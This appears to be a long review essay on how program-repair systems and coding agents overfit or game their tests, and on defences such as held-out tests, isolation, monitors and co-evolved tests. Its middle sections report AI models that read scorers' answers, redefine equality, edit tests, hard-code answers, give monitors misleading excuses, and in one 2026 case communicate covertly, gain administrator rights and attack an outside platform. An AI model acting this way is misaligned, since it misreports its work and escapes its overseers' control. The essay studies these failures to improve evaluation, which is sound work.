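*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) describes GenProg, an evolutionary system that repairs C programs. The user supplies a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. GenProg runs the tests to find which statements execute when a test fails, since the fault probably lies among them, and creates a population of random patches that change those statements. A patch can only delete pieces of the program or copy in pieces from elsewhere in it, on the assumption that a programmer who got something wrong in one place probably got it right in another. GenProg scores each patch by applying it, running the tests and taking a weighted count of the passes. Patches with higher scores are more likely to become parents, and selection, recombination and mutation repeat until a patch passes every test or time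 runs out.

People usually write tests with human programmers in mind, and GenProg found ways to pass them that no human programmer would try. Lehman and colleagues collected three examples. In the first, MIT Lincoln Labs gave GenProg a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. The tests also needed to check that the output contained the same numbers as the input.

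In another project, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched target outputs stored in text files. After several generations, many perfect scores appeared at once, although the programs were clearly broken. One candidate had deleted the target files when it ran, and the test function gave full marks when there was no file to compare, so the whole population got perfect scores. Counting a missing file as a failure would prevent these false perfect scores, but one candidate could still make all the others fail by deleting the files. Keeping the files where no candidate can write to them solves both problems.

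The third project limited each program's processor time to prevent runaway computation, but GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which uses no processor time. A limit on elapsed time would have caught them. In all three projects, the researchers eventually obtained working repairs by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour.

### Patches that pass the tests

These exploits were easy to spot because the programs were useless. It took longer to discover how many of GenProg's reasonable-looking patches were wrong. In its best-known evaluation, GenProg was credited with repairing 55 of 105 defects in large open-source programs. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) applied all 414 patches from that evaluation and compared the programs' outputs with the correct ones.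 They called a patch plausible if it gave the right output on every test in the original suite, and correct if it removed the defect.

Only 110 of the 414 patches were plausible, and only 5 were correct. The correct ones covered 2 of the 105 defects.

Most of the 304 implausible patches came from two faults in the evaluator. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, not that the image was correct. For the programming language PHP, the tests were not isolated from the program under test. The script that ran them was itself written in PHP, and GenProg ran it with the patched version of PHP, so a bad patch could break the test script as well as the program. GenProg also checked only part of the script's exit code, and that part was zero, meaning success, even when the script crashed. Only 29 of the 196 PHP patches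 were plausible.

Qi and colleagues found that 104 of the 110 plausible patches had the same effect as deleting one statement or block, or inserting one command to return or exit. Typically, one test triggered a defect in some feature and no other test used that feature, so removing the feature made the suite pass. One patch left the compression program gzip unable to decompress non-empty files. Another removed a faulty overflow check from libtiff, which restored a security hole that let remote attackers run their own code.

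To find out how much the evolutionary search was contributing, the researchers built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It forces a condition to be always true or always false, inserts a return statement, or deletes a statement, trying the possibilities in a fixed order. With the evaluator's faults corrected, Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 defects and correct ones for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg. If a system that only removes functionality can pass a test suite this often, the suite is a poor measure of repair. Running something like Kali is an easy way to check for this before trusting a more elaborate search.

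Qi and colleagues also corrected the evaluator, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and reran GenProg from the same random seeds wherever it had produced an incorrect patch. It found 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After the researchers added tests for those too, it found no patches. The stronger tests had removed the exploits, but GenProg could produce few correct patches. A later repair system could express correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and GenProg could have produced only 3 of those. The score also gave the search little guidance. Most of the faulty programs failed just one test, so a nearly correct patch got no credit.

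### Testing repairs on a second suite

Smith and colleagues also used held-out tests to measure this problem, but on many more programs, all much smaller. They collected 998 faulty versions of six homework assignments from an introductory C course, for which the instructor's solutions were 13 to 24 lines long. Each assignment had two independent test suites, one written by the instructor from the assignment's description and one generated by the researchers with a tool that looks for inputs covering every branch of the instructor's solution. GenProg searched for patches using the instructor's tests, and the researchers then ran its successful patches on the generated tests.

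GenProg found a patch for 60 per cent of the 778 programs that failed at least one of the instructor's tests. The median patch passed all the tests used to build it but only 75 per cent of the held-out ones, and the mean was 68.7 per cent. Patches built with fewer tests did worse. When a program had passed most of its tests before the repair, the patch was at least as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them. Patches built with the generated suite did much worse on the instructor's tests than patches built with the instructor's tests did on the generated suite.

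Random mutation is not the cause of this. A second repair tool in the same study used plain random search and also had a median of 75 per cent. Le, Thung and colleagues also found overfitting in semantics-based repair, which analyses the program and constructs a patch to meet the conditions that the tests imply. Any method that stops at the first program to pass a fixed set of tests can overfit to them, including a coding agent that edits until the tests pass.

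Program repair thus supports both holding out tests and isolating the evaluator, and neither practice can replace the other. If the patched PHP runs the test script, it can corrupt a held-out test as easily as a visible one. Even perfect isolation does not catch a patch that deletes an untested feature.

### How a hidden test wears out

A held-out test works because the search has had no chance to adapt to it. Once the test's results help decide which candidates survive, the test becomes part of the fitness function, even if no candidate can read it.

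Suppose a search produces 1,000 programs, each correct on 70 per cent of possible inputs, and a researcher picks the one that does best on 20 hidden tests. If the programs' errors are independent, there is about a 55 per cent chance that at least one program passes all 20. On 20 fresh tests, that program would pass about 14. Its perfect score was misleading because the researcher used the hidden tests to choose among 1,000 programs, even though the tests themselves were sound.

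Repeated feedback is worse. If the 20 tests are yes-or-no questions, a searcher that sees the questions but learns only how many answers were right can flip one answer at a time and keep every flip that raises the total. It will reach a perfect score within 21 submissions without understanding any of the questions. Mutation and selection work in much the same way. GenProg never reads its tests, but the score alone was enough for it to produce patches that fitted them.

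In Smith and colleagues' study, students could submit their homework as often as they liked. Each time, an automatic grader told them how many of the instructor's tests they had passed, but not what the tests were. Their final programs still overfitted to those tests, and GenProg did no worse than the students.

Tests hidden from a language model's prompt are not held out if they determine its reward in training, because every update then carries some information about them into the model. A habit that satisfies carelessly written tests in general will keep earning reward on new problems, while memorised answers to one problem are of little use on the next. Khalifa and colleagues could count cheating in their arithmetic game because their second check never affected training. Even choosing the best checkpoint by a held-out score makes the test somewhat less reliable, though far more slowly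 than using it at every training step.

### How often coding agents exploit their tests

Coding agents use the same kinds of exploit as GenProg, and some that require much more knowledge. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do on their own, describes several by OpenAI's o3. METR asked o3 to write a fast routine for a graphics processor. The model's code searched the running scoring program for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned that. It also disabled the synchronisation that the scorer needed to time the code properly. On another task, o3 redefined the equality operator so that any comparison with its output returned true. As with PHP, the scorer ran where the candidate could alter it.

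METR found exploits in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. Exploits were more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30 per cent. On RE-Bench the model could see the whole scoring function, which may have both given it the idea of bypassing the function and made that easier to do. But the RE-Bench tasks were also harder, and the software around the model was different, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of visibility.

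Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* to measure cheating without having to judge each solution. They took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. In the "one-off" version they changed one expected answer, and in the "conflicting" version they added a test that contradicted another. They told the models to follow the instructions and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong, so any pass meant the model had cheated. Some models edited the tests despite orders not to. Others wrote code that recognised the test inputs and handled them differently, or that counted how often the test called a function so that it could return different answers to the same input. One GPT-5 solution wrapped an error code in an object that counted as equal to any text.

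In September 2026 Joseph Rogero of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute surveyed newer measurements. The table sets some of them beside the earlier ones.

| Source | Model | Tasks | Rate of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2025 | o3 | HCAST | 0.7% of runs |
| Zhong and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-5 | Real software bugs, one-off | 76% of tasks |
| Zhong and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-5 | Real software bugs, conflicting | 54% of tasks |
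| Zhong and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-5 | Short programming problems, one-off | 2.9% of tasks |
| METR, 2026, in Rogero (2026), *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* | Claude Opus 4.6 | Early version of MirrorCode | About 80% of attempts |
| Cursor, 2026, in Rogero | Claude Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-bench Pro | 63% of successful solutions |

These percentages count different things and don't form a trend. The impossible tasks show what a model does when honest work cannot succeed, which is rare in ordinary use. The MirrorCode figure includes failed attempts. The figure from Cursor, which makes a code editor, counts solutions the model looked up instead of working out. The evidence on whether stronger models cheat more is mixed, as Rogero notes, and varies by developer and benchmark. Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning is responsible for cheating. A 2026 benchmark by Kunvar Thaman linked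 it to a rise in exploit rates from 0.6 to 13.9 per cent.

### Held-out tests for coding agents

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, applied the method of the homework study to agents that build whole systems, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. Each of the 30 tasks has a written specification and two test suites. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the held-out tests combine the same features as a real user would. For a database, the visible suite tests joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a held-out test may need all three in one query. The measure is the gap between the two pass rates,

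Δ = s_visible − s_held-out

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests whatever model they used, but their scores on the held-out tests varied widely. The gap between the two scores was smaller for stronger models and larger for bigger projects. At the 90th percentile, it grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

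One run closely resembles GenProg. The task was to write a C compiler. A coding agent wrote the changes, and an outer search program kept extending whichever version passed the most visible tests. At one point the agent produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the held-out ones. Later the agent ran the test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. This version looked up each test program and printed the stored answer. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, and the search chose it over the real compiler.

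Zhao and colleagues call Δ the reward hacking gap, but deliberate exploits like this one were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature and the pieces didn't work together. For that reason, one database passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the held-out ones. A large gap shows that the visible score is too high, but not whether the agent cheated or just did poor work. The difference may not matter to someone choosing which program to use, but it matters a good deal to someone deciding whether to repair the tests or the training.

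Showing the agents more tests had mixed results. When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the database gap fell from 35 points to 9, but the compiler gap rose by 25 points, and on several tasks the gap hardly changed. GenProg's reruns had a similar result. Better tests help if the search can produce a correct program and failed to only because the earlier tests didn't reward one.

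### Hiding tests and locking them

Zhong and colleagues compared three levels of access to the tests on their impossible versions of real bug-fixing tasks. With full access, agents could read and change the tests. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original, possible tasks. An agent can hardly satisfy a contradictory test that it has never seen, so the drop in cheating shows that the agents lost the opportunity to cheat but is little evidence about how inclined they were to do so.

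Making the tests read-only restored the agents' performance on honest work and stopped them from editing the tests. This helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by doing so. It did not stop models from treating the test inputs as special cases or redefining comparisons, which requires changing only their own code.

Feedback had a drawback here too. When models could submit several times and received a report of the failed tests after each attempt, their average success rate on the original tasks rose from 80 to 83 per cent, but their cheating rate on the conflicting ones also rose, from 33 to 38 per cent. For some models, an option to stop and ask for human help reduced cheating more than locking the files did. It lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent, but made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

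The candidate that deleted GenProg's target files did so by accident, and a simple file permission would have stopped it. Recent agents are good at getting around barriers, so isolation has to be strong enough for the agent that is actually running. Rogero reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, hid exploits in its intermediate submissions that revealed a task's hidden test suite. The barrier had to let these submissions through so that the evaluator could score them. In another case, OpenAI's models spent over two months exploiting an internal software management system, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator rights. OpenAI found out in early July 2026, removed the access, patched the flaws and continued training. Days later the models found another way to communicate through the same system, and they went on to attack the AI platform Hugging Face, apparently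 to cheat on their tests.

### Detecting exploits by reading the work

Another safeguard is to have a second model read what the agent did. On Zhong and colleagues' short programming problems, such monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent of the cheating. On the real software bugs, with many files to read, they caught 42 to 65 per cent. Some agents had given plausible excuses. In one case, the test required an outdated setting that the task was supposed to remove. The agent said it was keeping the setting for "backward compatibility", and the monitor accepted this explanation.

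*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tests the detectors themselves. It uses 517 simulated coding sessions, 249 of them without exploits, and covers 54 kinds of exploit. A language model wrote the sessions and three software engineers checked them. The best detector, GPT-5.2, scored 45 per cent when it judged sessions one at a time and 63 per cent when it could compare several. The score is an average that counts false alarms as well as missed exploits, so it isn't directly comparable with the catch rates above. Models had the most trouble with exploits they could recognise only by understanding what the code was for, though the human engineers handled these well.

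GRPO already produces several answers to each prompt, so comparing them seems a natural way to detect exploits. However, Deshpande and colleagues found that detection improved when more of the sessions in a group were free of exploits. A detector of this kind would therefore probably do worse as an exploit spread through training, which is when trainers would need it most.

METR warns against simply penalising a model whenever a monitor catches an exploit, because this also rewards exploits that the monitor misses. It suggests using the monitor to find the flaw and then repairing the scoring function, much as evolutionary researchers have long watched their runs, patched the flaws and run again.

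### What gets through

If MIT Lincoln Labs had held out half of its sorting tests, the empty list would have passed those too, because they would also have checked only the order. Writing the second suite independently helps, as it did in the homework study, but two people working from the same incomplete specification may well omit the same thing. Ordinary tests of output are also poor at detecting security holes or code that nobody could maintain. Zhao and colleagues caution that even a gap of zero doesn't prove a program correct, because the held-out suite is finite as well.

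Held-out tests also do not detect when an agent obtained a correct answer improperly. A bug fix copied from the project's public history will pass any fair test of the fix, however well hidden, so the copied solutions in Cursor's review would have looked like successes. Blocking the agent's internet access prevents some of this copying, and reading the session transcript may reveal it.

Isolation has the opposite weakness. It protects the evaluator's files and memory, but it would not have stopped the lookup-table compiler, which touched neither. That compiler scored well because the visible tests were always the same programs. Using the held-out suite to pick a better compiler would have begun to make that suite less reliable too. A long enough search therefore needs new tests, which some researchers obtain by evolving them against the programs.

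## Tests that evolve against the solutions

Competitive co-evolution produces new tests automatically. The algorithm keeps two populations, one of candidate solutions and one of tests. Solutions score by passing the current tests, and tests score by making the current solutions fail. If many solutions share a weakness, the tests that expose it leave more offspring, and the weakness soon lowers solutions' scores more than it raises them. The method is also known as self-play (Nolfi and Pagliuca, 2025).

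### Hillis's sorting networks

*Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Hillis, 1990) applies the method to designing sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons. Each step compares the numbers in two given positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Shorter lists make faster programs and smaller circuits. For 16 numbers, people had reduced the record from 65 comparisons in 1962 to 60 in 1969, and at least twice during that time experts believed nobody could do better.

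Hillis bred 65,536 networks on a parallel computer, each with between 60 and 120 comparisons. All the networks started with the same 32 comparisons, which most of the best known networks share. Hillis scored each network by the percentage of randomly sampled sequences it sorted correctly, and the better half reproduced. After up to 5,000 generations, the best network had 65 comparisons, which only equalled the 1962 record.

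Hillis introduced co-evolution to solve two problems with the search, not to stop networks from exploiting gaps in the tests. Once the search had found a reasonable network, it could hardly improve it without making it worse first. The tests were also inefficient. After a few generations, almost all the viable networks could sort most of the sequences, so the results did little to distinguish better networks from worse ones.

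The second population consisted of groups of 10 to 20 test sequences. Networks and groups shared a grid, and each network was tested on the group at its own location. The group's score was the number of its sequences that the network failed to sort. Hillis called the networks hosts and the groups of tests parasites. The best network evolved with parasites had 61 comparisons, one more than the record low. Runs without parasites tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, but runs with parasites showed no sign of this after tens of thousands. Each generation was also quicker, because each network needed only a few well-chosen tests.

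*A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (Casas, 2015) criticises Hillis's paper for lacking proper measurements. Hillis says that the runs with parasites were consistently better and faster, but gives only the best result of each kind and not the number of runs. Most of the evidence on whether co-evolution helps, and why, comes from later experiments.

### Tests that target a shortcut

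Hillis had other aims, but the method is directly relevant to overfitting to fixed cases. *Automatic Software Generation and Improvement Through Search Based Techniques* (Arcuri, 2009) gives the example of a program that must take the lengths of three sides and return 0 if they don't form a triangle, 1 if the triangle is scalene, 2 if it is isosceles and 3 if it is equilateral. There is one test of each kind: (5, −2, 3), (4, 3, 6), (9, 9, 16) and (3, 3, 3). The formula a + b − c passes all four without checking whether the sides form a triangle or which sides are equal. A program that uses this formula keeps its perfect score if the tests never change, but if they evolve, a test such as (5, 5, 5), for which the formula returns 5 instead of 3, scores well as soon as the formula starts to spread.

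Cartlidge's *Rules of Engagement* (2004) makes the same point with an example from tennis. A player who faces a fixed set of right-handed opponents can win by exploiting their right-handedness. When the opponents evolve too, those who lose this way leave few offspring, so the bias toward right-handedness is unlikely to last.

Pagie and Mitchell observed this in *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search*. They evolved rules for a row of 149 cells, each containing a 0 or a 1. At every step, the rule updates each cell based on its own value and those of the three cells on either side. The rule has to turn the whole row into 1s if the row began with more 1s than 0s, and into 0s otherwise. This is hard because no cell has information about the whole row. Evolution often finds rules that take a shortcut. They turn the row into all 0s unless it contains a solid block of about seven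 or more 1s, in which case they spread that block. Rows with many 1s usually contain such blocks, so the shortcut often works. Better rules produce patterns that move along the row and carry information between distant regions.

The researchers ran 100 simulations with tests that evolved and 100 with new random tests in every generation. The evolving tests led to the better kind of rule in 86 runs, and the random tests in only 2. When the shortcut was common, many of the evolving tests were rows with mostly 0s and one solid block of 1s, or the reverse. Random rows with the same proportion of 1s seldom contain such blocks. Random variation in the tests, which roboticists also use, left the shortcut in place in almost every run because random rows rarely penalised it enough.

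In a third set of runs, only the proportion of 1s in each test could evolve, and the computer filled in the row at random. Tests could become harder as the rules improved, but could not evolve patterns that targeted a particular weakness. Better rules appeared in 23 of these 100 runs. Adjusting the difficulty thus helped somewhat, but most of the advantage came from targeting the shortcut.

Targeting also reduced accuracy on difficult random rows. In the runs where better rules evolved, the best rule from each classified 76 per cent of these rows correctly on average, compared with 80 per cent when the tests could not contain specific patterns. Pagie and Mitchell suggest that the rules had adapted to the unusual rows in the evolving tests.

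Their scoring of the tests probably helped as well. A test scored zero if the rule classified it correctly, and otherwise scored the distance between its proportion of 1s and one half. Rows whose proportion is close to one half are the hardest to classify, so the highest scores went to easy cases that the rule got wrong. This is a good way to look for shortcuts, but the designer has to know in advance which cases are easy.

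### How co-evolution goes wrong

In co-evolution, a score depends on the current opponents, which can cause several kinds of failure. Cartlidge has most studied disengagement, in which one side wins every contest. All solutions then score the same, as do all tests, so selection can't favour the better ones. GRPO stalls similarly when all the answers in a group get the same mark, but evolving populations keep mutating and tend to get worse. Disengagement is more likely when one side's task is easier. At the start of Hillis's problem, for example, finding a list that is hard to sort is easier than finding a network that sorts well.

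Another failure is cycling, in which the solutions and tests keep adapting to each other but neither improves, as in rock, paper, scissors. In Pagie and Mitchell's task, a rule that turns every row into 0s does well while most tests contain mostly 0s. Tests with mostly 1s then spread, followed by rules that turn every row into 1s, and then tests with mostly 0s return.

Solutions can also overfit to their current opponents. If one population of tennis players reacts slowly, a competing population may evolve to hit the ball harder and harder while its accuracy and stamina decline, until its players would lose to any decent all-rounder.

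Finally, the two populations can settle into a mediocre stable state. Cartlidge imagines two populations of chess players who take turns playing white. If everybody loses on purpose as black, everybody wins half their games and nobody has to learn to play well. Populations can reach this kind of state without any agreement. When programs have to predict coin tosses, half of them may always predict heads and the other half tails. Each program is right about half the time, as a random guesser would be, but any opponent with a biased coin can beat half of them completely.

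These failures are hard to notice, because a rising score may mean that the solutions have improved or that the tests have become easier. Cartlidge compares the problem to British school exams. Pass rates had risen for 21 consecutive years, but the exams had changed along with the teaching, so no one could tell from the pass rates whether the pupils had improved. He suggests giving a small group of pupils the same secret exam every year. Co-evolution still needs a held-out test for the same reason. Hillis had an ideal one, since a network that sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s will sort any sequence. For 16 inputs there are 65,536 such sequences, and Cartlidge reports that Hillis ran the best network of each generation on all of them to measure progress.

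Where no such test exists, researchers can play the best individual of each generation against the best opponents from every earlier generation. Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller introduced a plot of these results, in which steady progress appears as a smooth gradient and cycling as diagonal bands. Cartlidge found that the plots can be ambiguous and recommended using them alongside other methods.

### Rewarding tests that sometimes lose

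A natural parasite that kills its hosts too quickly may die out with them, so it isn't always best for it to be as harmful as possible. Cartlidge and Bullock, in *Caring versus Sharing*, applied this idea to disengagement. They divide each test-setter's win rate by that of the best test-setter in the same generation to get x, and then give it the score

f(x, λ) = 2x/λ − x²/λ²

where λ, which they call virulence, is between 0.5 and 1. The formula can also be written as 1 − (x/λ − 1)², which shows that the score peaks at 1 when x equals λ and falls equally on both sides.

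| Relative win rate x | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 0.75 | Score at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |

With λ at 1, more wins always mean a higher score. Cartlidge and Bullock used tournament selection, which depends only on the order of the scores, so this setting is the same as ordinary co-evolution. With λ at 0.75, a test-setter that always wins scores 0.89, while one that wins three quarters of the time scores 1. With λ at 0.5, the formula becomes 4x(1 − x), and a test-setter that beats every solution scores 0, the same as one that beats none. The aim is to favour tests that some solutions pass and others fail, because only those tests help selection choose between solutions.

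They first tried this on a simple problem called Counting Ones. There are two populations, one of solutions and one of test-setters, each with 25 strings of 100 bits that all start at 0. In each contest, the string with more 1s wins. An observer can measure a string's quality by counting its 1s, but the algorithm uses only the contest results. The researchers gave the test-setters an advantage by making three quarters of their mutations produce a 1, compared with half for the solutions.

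In a typical run with λ at 1, the populations disengaged at around generation 150, re-engaged by chance, and then disengaged for another 250 generations. During that time the test-setters drifted back towards 75 1s and the solutions towards 50, as they would under mutation alone. When the researchers repeated the run from the same random seed but lowered λ to 0.75 at generation 250, the populations did not disengage a second time. With λ at 0.75 from the start, the populations stayed engaged and both kept a high number of 1s.

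In Cartlidge's thesis, baseline solutions that faced new random strings in every generation reached about 60 ones. Engaged co-evolution did much better, but disengaged solutions drifted to about 50, so co-evolution can do worse than random testing when it disengages.

The second experiment, a matching game, compares moderated virulence with resource sharing, a common way of maintaining diversity in which all the winners against an opponent split the credit for beating it. Solutions try to match a test-setter's bits. Some contests count only the positions where the test-setter has a 1, and others only those where it has a 0. The more 1s the test-setter has, the more likely a contest is to count the 1s. A solution made mostly of 1s is therefore good at the first kind of contest and bad at the second. Cartlidge and Bullock show a typical run for each of four set-ups.

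| Set-up | What happened to the solutions |
|---|---|
| Ordinary co-evolution | They cycled between mostly 1s and mostly 0s, with some disengagement |
| Resource sharing | They split into two groups of specialists and stayed there |
| Moderated virulence (λ = 0.5) | They became generalists that could win both kinds of contest |
| Both | They split into specialists at first, then became generalists |

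Resource sharing stopped the cycling but led to a mediocre stable state like that of the coin predictors. Test-setters won about half their contests against the two groups of specialists, the most they could win. But with λ at 0.5, they scored best by winning half as often as the most successful test-setter. This moved them away from the stable state and made it easier for generalists to evolve.

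Moderation makes the tests less demanding, and Cartlidge measured how much this hinders progress. He had a single population of Counting Ones strings play against itself, which kept it engaged at every value of λ. After 600 generations, the strings averaged 99.1 per cent ones with λ at 1, 94.8 per cent at 0.75 and 75.1 per cent at 0.5. The best setting is therefore the highest λ that keeps the populations engaged, but this changes during a run, and in 2003 Cartlidge and Bullock had no successful way to adjust it automatically.

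The formula also can't end disengagement once it has begun. If every test-setter wins every contest, x is 1 for all of them, and they all get the same score whatever λ is. In Cartlidge's experiments, lowering λ did not change how long disengaged populations took to re-engage, though it made them more likely to stay engaged afterwards.

Moderating the test-setters can also hide exploits. Suppose an exploit has spread to every solution, and one new test exposes it. Every solution fails that test, so with λ at 0.5 the test scores zero and probably disappears. This is reasonable for the search, because a test that every solution fails gives no guidance on which solutions are better. But it is also the test the designer most needs to see, so a designer who moderates the test-setters should keep a separate record of such tests and review them.

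### Keeping old opponents, sharing credit and separating populations

Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew developed two other widely used remedies in the 1990s, which Casas reviews. The first, the hall of fame, is meant to prevent cycling. The algorithm saves the best opponent of each generation, and solutions must compete against a selection of these as well as the current opponents. A solution therefore no longer benefits from losing the ability to beat an old opponent. Sims had used a simpler version, in which each creature competed for a cube against the best creature of the previous generation.

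The hall of fame becomes a problem as it grows. With 50 current opponents and one addition per generation, the current opponents make up half of all opponents after 50 generations and less than 5 per cent after 1,000. Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano, who evolved pairs of Khepera robots as predator and prey, objected that this leaves less and less pressure to deal with the current opponents. Cartlidge adds that the process becomes more like ordinary evolution against fixed tests, and that the problem of local optima returns.

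This objection is weaker for software than for games. Being able to beat an old champion may not help against a new one, but a correct program must pass the old tests as well as the new ones. Programmers already keep tests that once caught a fault, so that they will notice if it returns. As long as enough new tests are still being added, the main drawback of keeping old ones is the computing time they take.

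Rosin and Belew's other remedy, competitive fitness sharing, is the form of resource sharing used in the matching game. Each opponent is worth one point, split equally among the solutions that beat it. If ten programs pass a test, each gets a tenth of a point, but if only one passes, it gets the whole point. This protects a program that can do something rare, even if it is otherwise mediocre. It does not force different skills to be combined in one program, which is why specialists could persist in the matching game.

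Spatial separation also preserves variety. Hillis, Pagie and Mitchell placed their populations on grids where individuals compete and reproduce only with their neighbours, so a new strategy takes time to spread and different strategies can survive in different places. In earlier work with Paulien Hogeweg, Pagie found that a co-evolving population on a grid cycled when individuals were constantly mixed, but produced good general solutions when they stayed in place. Pagie and Mitchell's comparison can't confirm this, because all three versions used a grid.

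Williams (2004), in *An Examination of Coevolutionary Learning*, compared several of these ideas on the problem of evolving a formula to match a given function of two variables at 676 points. Williams ran each method 50 times and counted a run as successful if it produced a formula that was accurate to within 0.01 at every point and survived for 50 generations.

| How the algorithm tested each formula | Successful runs |
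|---|---|
| On the 9 nearest evolving tests | 78% |
| On all 2,500 evolving tests | 52% |
| On 9 random points | 14% |
| On all 676 points, with credit shared | 12% |
| On all 676 points | 0% |

The last row is surprising because testing at all 676 points leaves no gaps to exploit, yet those runs made small improvements to existing formulas and never found a correct one. Pagie and Hogeweg, whose experiment Williams was repeating, thought that a formula tested on only a few points can improve on those first and on the rest later, whereas full testing makes it reduce all its errors at once. Co-evolution therefore helped here by letting the search escape local optima, as Hillis had wanted.

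The difference between 78 and 52 per cent suggests that local opponents help. But formulas in the first group also faced 9 tests rather than 2,500, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of distance from the effect of the number of tests. The figures also depend on details of the set-up. Pagie and Hogeweg had succeeded in 45 per cent of runs with co-evolution and 35 per cent with random points. Williams traced the difference in the co-evolution results to the choice of starting tests but could not explain the difference in the random-point results, even with Pagie's help.

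Pareto co-evolution treats the result against each opponent as a separate measure instead of adding up wins. Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack worked on the method, and Edwin de Jong and Pollack developed it further. One solution dominates another if it does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one, and the algorithm discards only dominated solutions. Suppose the opponents are four tests. Program A passes tests 1, 2 and 3, program B passes only test 2, and program C passes only test 4. The algorithm discards B because A dominates it, but keeps C because A fails test 4.

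This makes the population unlikely to lose a useful skill, but Cartlidge lists several drawbacks. The comparisons take a lot of computing, and the set of undominated solutions can become very large and hardly change. The designer still has to decide which solution to use. When Jason Noble and Richard Watson tried the method on poker, it beat an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, but Casas did not find the results remarkable.

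### What decides whether a test is correct

All these experiments have a reliable way to judge the result of a test, because it is easy to check whether a list is in order or which string contains more 1s. Software is usually harder to judge, because a test needs both an input and a way to tell whether the output is right, which testers call an oracle.

In *Coevolving Programs and Unit Tests from their Specification*, Arcuri and Yao (2007) used a formal specification as the oracle. Such a specification defines in logic which inputs a program must accept and what must be true of the result, but not how to compute it. The specification for sorting, for example, requires each element of the output to be no greater than the next, and the output to have the same length as the input and contain the same values the same number of times. GenProg's empty list would have failed the length requirement.

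The tests that evolve are only inputs. To mark a program, the system runs it on an input t and uses the specification to compute a number c, which is zero if the result is correct and grows with the size of the error. If the answer should be 100, an output of 99 therefore counts as a smaller failure than an output of 0. This gives the search some guidance, which GenProg lacked when a faulty program failed just one test. Programs evolve to make the sum of c over all the tests as small as possible, apart from small penalties for length and for errors such as division by zero. Tests evolve to make their own sum over all the programs as large as possible:

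f(t) = Σ_g c(t, g(t))

where g(t) is the output of program g on input t. If the specification does not allow an input, c is zero, so a test can't score by posing an impossible problem.

Arcuri and Yao solved four problems in this way, and Arcuri's thesis extended the work to seven problems, including finding the largest number in a list, classifying triangles, sorting and finding a median. The system bred 5,000 programs for up to 200 generations against 60 evolving tests and an archive of 40. Arcuri reports success only on small programs. He also points out that a program may contain a special instruction that makes it fail on one untested input. Evolving tests make it harder for such a program to survive, but do not rule it out.

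Evolved tests also can't catch faults that the specification doesn't cover. Arcuri's specification for the median requires the right answer but doesn't require the program to leave the original list unchanged. A program can return the correct median and scramble the user's list without failing any test. Arcuri knew about this gap and left it open because closing it would have made the problem much harder to solve. Co-evolution can therefore reduce overfitting when the oracle is right and there are too few test cases, but it can't fix a gap in the specification.

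Few programs start with a formal specification. In 2007 Arcuri and Yao thought writing one was usually easier than writing the program, but in 2009 Arcuri thought it might be harder. In his thesis he considers two alternatives. If the goal is a faster version of an existing program, the old program can supply the right answers for as many inputs as the tests require. If people have to work out the answers by hand, the pool of tests will be limited, and co-evolution can only choose the most useful ones from it. Solutions may then overfit to the whole pool.

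If tests supply their own expected answers and nothing checks them, a test can earn reward for making programs fail just by being wrong. A test that expects 2 + 2 to be 5 fails every correct program and gets the highest possible score. Moderated virulence would penalise that test for winning too often, but it would still reward a wrong test that about half the programs happened to pass. Selection would then favour the programs that shared the test's mistake. The same problem arises when one language model writes code and another writes the tests.

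## Training a language model and its tests together

A language model that writes a unit test usually writes the expected output too, and there is seldom a formal specification like Arcuri's to check that output against. Researchers who train code-writing and test-writing models together by reinforcement learning therefore need another way to identify incorrect tests. Most of these researchers rely on tests or solutions that someone has already checked.

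### CURE

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CURE, a system in which one language model writes both the programs and the tests. Each training problem comes with some ground-truth tests, which are already known to be right. For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 new tests. The system runs every program on every test and records the results in a table with a row for each program and a column for each test. A program's reward is the number of ground-truth tests it passes, and it counts as correct if it passes all of them.

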